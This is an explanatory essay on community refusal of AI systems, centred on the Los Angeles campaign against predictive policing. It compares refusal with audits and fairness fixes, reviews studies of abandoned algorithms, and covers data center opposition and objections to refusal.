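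British campaigners differ on how far to restrict predictive policing. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the civil liberties organization Liberty that was open in September 2026, calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory. It asks for independent testing before any police AI is used, a ban on only those systems that testing finds unsafe or discriminatory, a named person accountable for each decision, a right for people to challenge the results, and a regulator to enforce the rules. Amnesty's position is closer to refusal.

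## Community refusal as an approach to governing AI

Amnesty International UK and Liberty disagree about whether a good test result is enough for police to be allowed to use a prediction system. People who favor refusal think it is not. They argue that the people on whom an institution uses a technology may have reasons to reject it that no improvement would address, and that officials should treat their rejection as a decision instead of one comment among many. Computer scientists also use "refusal" in an unrelated sense, for a chatbot declining a request, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes the two.

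### The Algorithmic Ecology

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition expressed its version of the idea in the Algorithmic Ecology, a tool for organizers that it made with Free Radicals, a group started by disillusioned science students. They published it in March 2020, about six weeks before the LAPD dropped PredPol. One form of the tool is a zine, a folded booklet with a question about an algorithm on each page and a blank diagram for the answers on the back. In Broken Pencil, a magazine about zines, the two groups wrote that ending the harm from such algorithms means abolishing the institutions and ideologies that produce them.

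With facts that came out in Los Angeles, the answers for PredPol might look like this.

| Question in the zine | Answer for PredPol | Whom a campaign could press |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the algorithm? | Researchers at UCLA, in work that the LAPD took part in | The university |
| Who benefits from it? | The founders and other shareholders, including the UCLA Foundation | The foundation |
| What human logic does it use? | One theft makes another nearby more likely | Researchers who vouch for the forecasts |
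| What ideology does it uphold? | More patrols make a neighborhood safer | The Police Commission and the City Council |

The diagram moves the argument from the software to specific people whom a campaign could ask to stop. This focus on people also explains why the coalition sued over its request for Brantingham's communications with the LAPD a year after the department had stopped using the product.

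The diagram's weakness is that it shows connections without showing how much each one matters. The Los Angeles police chief stopped using PredPol during a budget crisis, and there is no sign that the university's role affected the decision. Almost any technology also has ties to some institution or idea that somebody rejects, so the diagram cannot separate harmful tools from harmless ones and leaves that judgment to the people who fill it in. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition does not reject data as such. It wrote in the introduction to a zine on data reforms, "It's not that we think data can never be useful".

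### Where the idea of refusal comes from

In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) started from informed consent in medical research, where a researcher who wants a patient's tissue explains the study and asks for permission. Benjamin noticed that this rule links being informed with saying yes, and asked what rights people have when they understand the proposal and say no. She examined three cases of "biodefectors", her term for people who resisted being drafted into science and technology, and concluded that individual choice was too narrow a foundation for ethics.

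One person's refusal could not end Operation LASER's list of Chronic Offenders. The LAPD did not ask people for permission to put them on the list, and a man who refused to talk to officers at his door would still have been on it.

Community organizers and scholars in the Our Data Bodies project interviewed residents of poor neighborhoods in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles about how institutions collected and used their data. They turned their findings into the *Digital Defense Playbook* (2018), a set of workshop exercises. Mariella Saba, one of the project's organizers, also worked with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition.

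In August 2019, Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia brought scholars together for a workshop on feminist data studies, and ten of them wrote a declaration. *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, by Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, reprints it with reflections. Each clause pairs a refusal with a commitment. The first refuses the assumption that data carries the same risks for everyone, and commits the signers to acknowledging how past violence and exploitation have left some communities more vulnerable. According to *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, an announcement from IRWG, the University of Michigan's gender research institute, the pairs follow Benjamin's advice to imagine the world one wants while taking apart the one that exists.

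The anthropologist Carole McGranahan distinguishes refusal from resistance. In resistance, a weaker party pushes back against a stronger one, while in refusal, people act as equals and withdraw from the relationship, often to build something else together. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) uses this distinction in a study of older Korean immigrants and digital technology. By McGranahan's definition, the coalition both resisted and refused. It testified to the Police Commission week after week, thereby acknowledging that the commissioners held the power, but it would not choose among the versions of a program they would consider.

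Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias compare refusals of data collection on four points: whether people are free to decide, alone or as a group; whether they act before or after the harm; whether the refusal can change anything; and who bears the burden of it. On the second point, the coalition was late, since it published its main report on predictive policing in 2018, when LASER had been running for more than six years.

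Refusing is much easier for people who can stop using a tool. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business planning tool at a small business center, 18 of 48 users declined to let the researchers collect their data, and some users avoided the AI for particular tasks. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) avoided generative AI or took their art off searchable platforms. Someone who lives in a PredPol box cannot opt out this way, so only a collective decision can protect them.

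### Refusal compared with audits and fairness corrections

An audit of the software that ranks bus stops by risk of robbery would test the rankings for errors and bias. An impact assessment would look for possible harm before the purchase, and a fairness correction would adjust the rankings until some measure came out equal.

Suppose two neighborhoods have ten robberies a month each, and the software assigns 80 hours of patrols to the first and 40 to the second. Correcting the disparity would give each neighborhood 60 hours. The total would still be 120 hours, and the second neighborhood would have 50% more policing than before. Residents who wanted better lighting and more frequent buses would be no closer to getting them.

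*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) borrows the term "algorithmic reformism" from the researcher Peter Polack for work that redesigns an algorithm without changing its purpose. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, quoted in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), goes further and argues that people should "viscerally reject the notion human beings should be placed in cages", regardless of which groups the algorithm treats equally.

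Abolitionists do not oppose every partial change. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) explain in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* that abolitionists distinguish reformist reforms, which stay within what the present system can accommodate, from non-reformist reforms, which reduce imprisonment and policing and move money into communities. Clearer criteria for LASER's list would have been a reformist reform. Ending the list comes closer to a non-reformist reform, though the LAPD kept the officers and the money.

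Campaigners who want to refuse a technology often need an audit first. Organizations cited Gender Shades, an audit that found large differences in the accuracy of commercial face software by race and gender, as one reason for suspending facial recognition. The Inspector General's audit of LASER played a similar role. An auditor can supply facts that campaigners cannot get themselves, which they can then use to reach a conclusion the auditor never considered.

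Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer a reason why consultation so rarely ends in refusal. Public agencies must document that they consulted people, so they record things they can count or sort into categories, such as attendance and "concerns". If forty residents come to a hearing and ask the city not to buy the bus stop software, the agency might report that forty participants raised privacy and bias, and respond with a privacy policy and a bias test. The report would be accurate but would omit the residents' demand that the city not buy the software. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap".

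The argument draws on 22 public documents about three programs: a child welfare scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; Detroit's police camera network, Project Green Light; and Oakland's surveillance law. In Allegheny County, the important choices came at procurement, before anyone consulted residents. Detroit held a full public process that changed nothing, and after years of fighting facial recognition there, the organizer Tawana Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland partly avoided these problems, though organizers had found an emergency loophole in its law.

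Documents show how officials recorded what they heard, but they are weaker evidence of why officials decided as they did. San Diego suggests that a lack of power, rather than poor records, can explain the outcome. Its advisory board put clear objections on the record, but the city council overruled them, and the board could not stop the purchase.

### Studies of abandoned systems

Two groups of researchers have collected cases in which organizations abandoned an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, and asked experts for more cases. They chose 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct, including campaigns that had failed. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems and were still using the other 16.

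"The Fall of an Algorithm" describes six phases in campaigns to abandon an algorithm: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The campaign in Pittsburgh went through most of them. In February 2017 the city began a predictive policing pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University without telling the public. People learned of it in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. Students filed records requests and found that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighborhoods involved. After the murder of George Floyd, the students held online teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures. In June 2020, three months before the city council passed a law restricting predictive policing, the city replied that the pilot was over.

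Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organizations that owned or used them chose to stop, and few explained why. Courts could force an organization to stop, but lawsuits took years. Lawyers for Medicaid patients in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care. Banning a type of system by law took far less time. Standalone systems, such as chatbots, were easier to drop than systems that an agency's other procedures depended on.

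Most organizations that stopped using an algorithm did not reopen the cases it had decided. Exam boards in the United Kingdom were an exception. After student protests in 2020, they withdrew every grade an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. The Dutch government paid 30,000 euros to each family that an algorithm had wrongly accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, a settlement paid $460,000 to three people whose home care the state had cut, but hundreds of others whose care was cut received nothing from it.

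The larger collection is from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 government systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States that officials had paused, canceled or banned in advance. Thirty-two were in policing and law. The researchers found the cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports and government documents, then listed every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

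| Factor | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticized it or protested | 26 |
| News organizations investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action, or lawmakers passed a ban | 19 |
| Officials were concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |

Including less common factors, such as political intervention and procurement disputes, the counts total 147, or about 2.4 per system. They show which factors tend to occur together but do not rank them by importance.

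Civil society groups had opposed 43 percent of the canceled systems. To judge whether the opposition made a difference, a researcher would also need to know what share of surviving systems such groups had opposed. Opposition would look very important if that share were 5 percent, but would seem to have had no effect if it were also 43 percent. Neither study allows this comparison, because Redden and colleagues studied only cancellations and the other study included only systems that had drawn calls for their abandonment.

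The studies are better evidence of which reasons persuade officials. Half of the cancellations involved doubts about whether the system worked, a question that many supporters of refusal consider secondary. The Los Angeles police chief likewise cited poor results when he ended LASER's bulletins. The government of the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside evaluators to review a trial of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and drew on their findings when it decided to drop the system.

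Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted before any known use of the technology, most of them on facial recognition. These are the purest examples of refusal in the collection and also the easiest for officials to accept, since they were giving up something they did not openly have.

### How people in Chicago used evidence of bias

Ziosi and Pruss studied how people use evidence that an algorithm is biased. They focused on a crime forecasting algorithm that University of Chicago researchers published in 2022 and that no police department had adopted. Its developers had also modeled arrests. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests there rose while arrests in poorer areas fell. The developers concluded that the police were favoring wealthy neighborhoods and suggested assigning patrols according to need.

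Read that way, poor neighborhoods had too little policing, which few critics of PredPol would accept. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area: seven from community organizations, six researchers, and five who worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. Some wanted to use the evidence to reform how police assign patrols. Others used it to reject prediction altogether, argue that crime has structural causes, expose the conduct of officials, or support the repair of families and communities. More powerful participants used it to reaffirm their authority. People with experience of the criminal justice system tended to trace the bias to the system as a whole, so more efficient patrols would not have satisfied them.

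Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each view is, and only eight of the participants knew the algorithm directly. The participants from community organizations were activists or service workers, whose views may differ from their neighbors'. But the study gives reason to doubt that proof of bias will lead people to refuse a tool. An abolitionist and a police chief can accept the same evidence of bias and still disagree about whether the city needs fewer patrols or different ones.

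### Researchers who refused in 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death, a group of mathematicians published a letter calling on colleagues to stop working with police departments. Well over a thousand people signed. Predictive policing was one of its main examples. The boycott was especially relevant to PredPol, because mathematicians had helped write and test its algorithm.

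The same month, the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scholars, asked the publisher Springer Nature not to publish a paper claiming that software could predict criminality from a photograph of a face. They argued that nobody is born with a trait called criminality. The records such software learns from show whom police arrested and courts convicted. Springer Nature did not publish the paper.

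That request targeted one publisher and one paper, while the mathematicians were asking thousands of people to turn down work, with no way to check whether they did. Crime prediction research continued, and the Chicago algorithm appeared two years later. Its developers presented it partly as a way to audit police, which shows how hard it is to say what a boycott covers. Sharma reports that academics also continued to publish and defend software that supposedly reads character or sexuality from faces. The boycott probably had little effect on police software, because the main ideas behind PredPol had been in print for years and companies could hire their own engineers.

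Refusal by researchers differs from refusal by residents because researchers withhold their own skill and usually lose little by doing so, but the two can support each other. In April 2019, more than a year before the mathematicians' letter, UCLA faculty and students asked the Los Angeles Police Commission to reject PredPol research. The coalition later formed a working group on academic complicity, which produced a zine to recruit students.

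### Proposals to forbid uses outright

Sharma argues that some tasks, such as reading criminality from a face, are impossible and that no better model will change this. This case for bans does not depend on who objects. Sharma calls systems built for such tasks "Impossible AI", provisionally includes predictive policing, and urges campaigners to stress that the systems cannot work. Officials are likely to listen, since doubts about effectiveness are the most common factor in the Data Justice Lab's collection. Sharma also warns critics against repeating sellers' inflated claims. A campaigner would do this by describing PredPol as all-seeing, when its boxes almost never contained a crime.

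The argument that a predictive tool doesn't work gives no reason to refuse one that does. Predicting from a photograph whether a stranger is a criminal may be impossible, but predicting that a busy parking lot will have more thefts than a quiet street is easy. In the anonymous jurisdiction that Jabri studied, patrols sent to locations chosen by PredPol seem to have prevented some serious crime. Campaigners there would need a reason other than failure to refuse the software.

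In the United States, Sharma found no major federal policy on such systems as of 2024. Early that year, a group of Democrats in Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing without proof that it was effective and did not discriminate. Like the test in Santa Cruz's ordinance, this request set a condition rather than refusing the technology. The European Union's partial prohibition is the most important exception to the general preference for conditions.

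Other proposals address who should be able to prohibit AI systems. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024), in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*, recommend prohibiting harmful automated systems and keeping alternatives for people who don't want to deal with an institution digitally. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that the people most harmed by military AI design and control a veto over it. Both proposals go further than the oversight laws in American cities, which let advisory boards object to a system but not block it.

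### Data centers

The most visible local opposition to AI now concerns data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, which use large amounts of electricity and often water. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. About $18 billion of that was blocked, and the rest was delayed.

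Residents have more power over data centers than over police software, because a developer needs land, permits and utilities, and local officials decide on many of these in public. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data center that residents opposed. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer then pursued the project on the same land under county rules, with a cooling system that would need much less water.

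Pandey and Saxena write that governments have responded in opposite ways to resistance of this kind. Some have tightened the rules on public input, and others have moved to take the decision away from local reviewers. Once local reviewers lose the decision, a neighborhood can refuse only at a higher level of government, where its votes count for less.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses a data center to show how a fair decision might work. The test is whether the communities that bear the water, electricity and utility costs can see the effects, challenge them and get them corrected. Jobs and tax revenue also count, so the public interest is in dispute from the start. Officials would then revisit the decision as reports arrive. This approach suits software, which a city can switch off, but it suits a data center less well because once the building is up, the city can revisit little except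 its operating conditions.

Many opponents of data centers object to problems such as noise or higher electricity bills rather than to AI, and some may use chatbots every day. Most of their campaigns have no connection to the one in Los Angeles, though they resemble it in form, since residents reject a project instead of negotiating over it.

MediaJustice opposed live facial recognition alerts in New Orleans and has also supported campaigns against data centers in the American South. Its August 2026 meeting with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition was about surveillance. The coalition says the aim is to "shut down the stalker state". The meeting could lead to joint work on data centers, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

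### What came from Los Angeles

Oulmane reports in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, an interview with Alexis Takahashi of Free Radicals, that organizers in other campaigns have used the Algorithmic Ecology to map fights over Palantir, bail reform, gang databases and two federal laws on online sex trafficking. A university technology ethics course also assigned it, according to the reading list *Algorithmic Ecology*.

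The campaign also shaped some of the research. Los Angeles is one of the Data Justice Lab's 12 detailed case studies, and Redden and colleagues thank Hamid Khan, Jamie Garcia and an official from the Inspector General's office for their help. Johnson and colleagues cite the coalition's own writing on how PredPol changed its name and slogan. Peter Polack took part in the coalition's organizing while at UCLA, according to the biographical note in his dissertation.

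Benjamin's article appeared two years before the coalition's main report on predictive policing, and the Manifest-No traces its origins to Black, Indigenous, queer and other feminist thinkers. The Los Angeles organizers did not invent refusal or need the theory to practice it, but they contributed a concrete example, with names, documents and an outcome that other people could study.

### Who speaks for a community

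Critics of refusal can ask who gave the refusers their authority. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, reporting on a 2023 workshop of 53 researchers, advocates and members of affected communities, acknowledge that "community" is ambiguous. Everyone belongs to several communities, members of a community don't all think alike, and institutions tend to pick one person and treat that person's view as everyone's. The report's working definition of community is the people most harmed by a system.

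The definition leaves out people who live in the same place and want the system. In Los Angeles, homeowners' associations donated money for license plate readers that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wants removed. In an Indian survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 60 percent supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. Policing also affects victims of car theft in South Los Angeles, and nobody elected the coalition to represent them. The coalition has made the same criticism of reformers who wanted better rules for national security surveillance, objecting that they "claimed to speak on behalf of" Muslims.

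The coalition could reply that police seldom ask anyone before adopting a tool. Pittsburgh's pilot ran for 20 months before the public heard of it. The coalition at least held open meetings and surveyed residents. This is a fair criticism of the police, but it does not show that the coalition speaks for Skid Row.

A public vote is a better answer. Bellingham's voters approved their ban with 57 percent of the vote, so nobody can say that a few activists imposed it. But police usually focus on a few neighborhoods, and a majority living elsewhere could approve a tool that residents of those neighborhoods would reject. A veto for those most affected would solve this problem, but somebody would again have to decide who they are.

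### Losing tools that help

Another objection is that a community may give up something useful. Jabri's results suggest that a department that stopped using PredPol would have had somewhat more serious crime, and some of the victims would have lived in the neighborhoods where police used it most. License plate readers find stolen cars. Whatever replaces a rejected tool may also be no fairer, as the Baltimore simulations suggested.

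Abandoning a system can also disrupt other services. When courts ruled against the algorithms that decided how much home care Medicaid patients received, officials had to rush to train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that agencies plan and budget for a way to work without an algorithm before they come to depend on one.

Supporters of refusal can point out that many of these tools had not been shown to help anyone. The LAPD could not demonstrate that LASER or PredPol reduced crime in Los Angeles, so the city gave up no proven benefit. It also makes sense to expect the institution that wants a tool to prove its value, because residents rarely have the data. If a tool has a measured benefit, abolitionists must also argue that its harm outweighs that benefit, or that the same money would prevent more crime if spent on something other than policing. The second claim is testable,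 but the Los Angeles campaign did not test it.

### Replacement by something less visible

When a community refuses a named product, an institution or company may do the same work under another name, as both the LAPD and PredPol did. Johnson and colleagues call the reappearance of an abandoned product "reincarnation". Takahashi told Oulmane that the other side kept changing its language, and that the names were so complicated that campaigners "couldn't have a catchy tagline".

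The Algorithmic Ecology partly addresses the problem of one program replacing another. A campaign that has mapped the department, the funders and the researchers can recognize a successor when the same people are behind it, as the coalition did with the LAPD's 2020 guidebook. But the Commission left the new program in place, and it had no product name that reporters knew and no software company to embarrass.

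The objection also shows that refusal depends on disclosure, a point abolitionists rarely stress. Johnson and colleagues found that organizations often used harmful algorithms for months or years before the public learned of them. The coalition itself used the state's public records law, a transparency reform, to investigate LASER. Refusal and disclosure are therefore less opposed than the coalition's criticism of oversight laws implies, even if disclosure alone rarely stops the use of an algorithm.

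### Private and distant systems

The coalition could confront the LAPD's leaders in a public meeting every week, but people affected by many AI systems have no such meeting. A landlord may buy software to screen tenants, or an employer may buy it to rank applicants, and the company that built it may be in another country.

Public opposition can also end privately owned systems. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were shut down faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. In May 2023, news broke that the National Eating Disorders Association had fired its helpline staff, who had voted to unionize, and planned to direct callers to a chatbot named Tessa. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots of the chatbot giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. The association shut it down within two days. In Brooklyn, tenants of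 Atlantic Plaza Towers organized with a legal group against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance, and the landlord dropped the plan.

In both cases people could see the system and tell whom to blame, but a rejected job applicant usually can do neither. Suppliers also have little reason to care about one refusal. When Arkansas settled over its home care algorithm, the state paid the whole amount and the algorithm's developer paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues recommend making suppliers share the liability, which would allow a refusal in one place to affect what they sell elsewhere.

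The large models behind chatbots are even harder to refuse, because their developers train them on data from millions of people in many countries. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes a partial remedy called SILO, which keeps sensitive data out of training and lets the model use it only when answering. People could then withdraw their data, which is very difficult once a model has been trained on it. The paper also cautions that governing data takes time and energy that many people do not want to give. A right to refuse would do little for them if they had to exercise it separately against every company.

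Community refusal is hardest with military AI. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the people harmed by autonomous weapons live mostly in the Middle East, East Africa and Central Asia, while the institutions that discuss rules for AI are mostly in richer countries. People living under a drone's flight path cannot stop it by petitioning a local council or boycotting a product. A proposed veto for them would need the consent of the governments that use the weapons.
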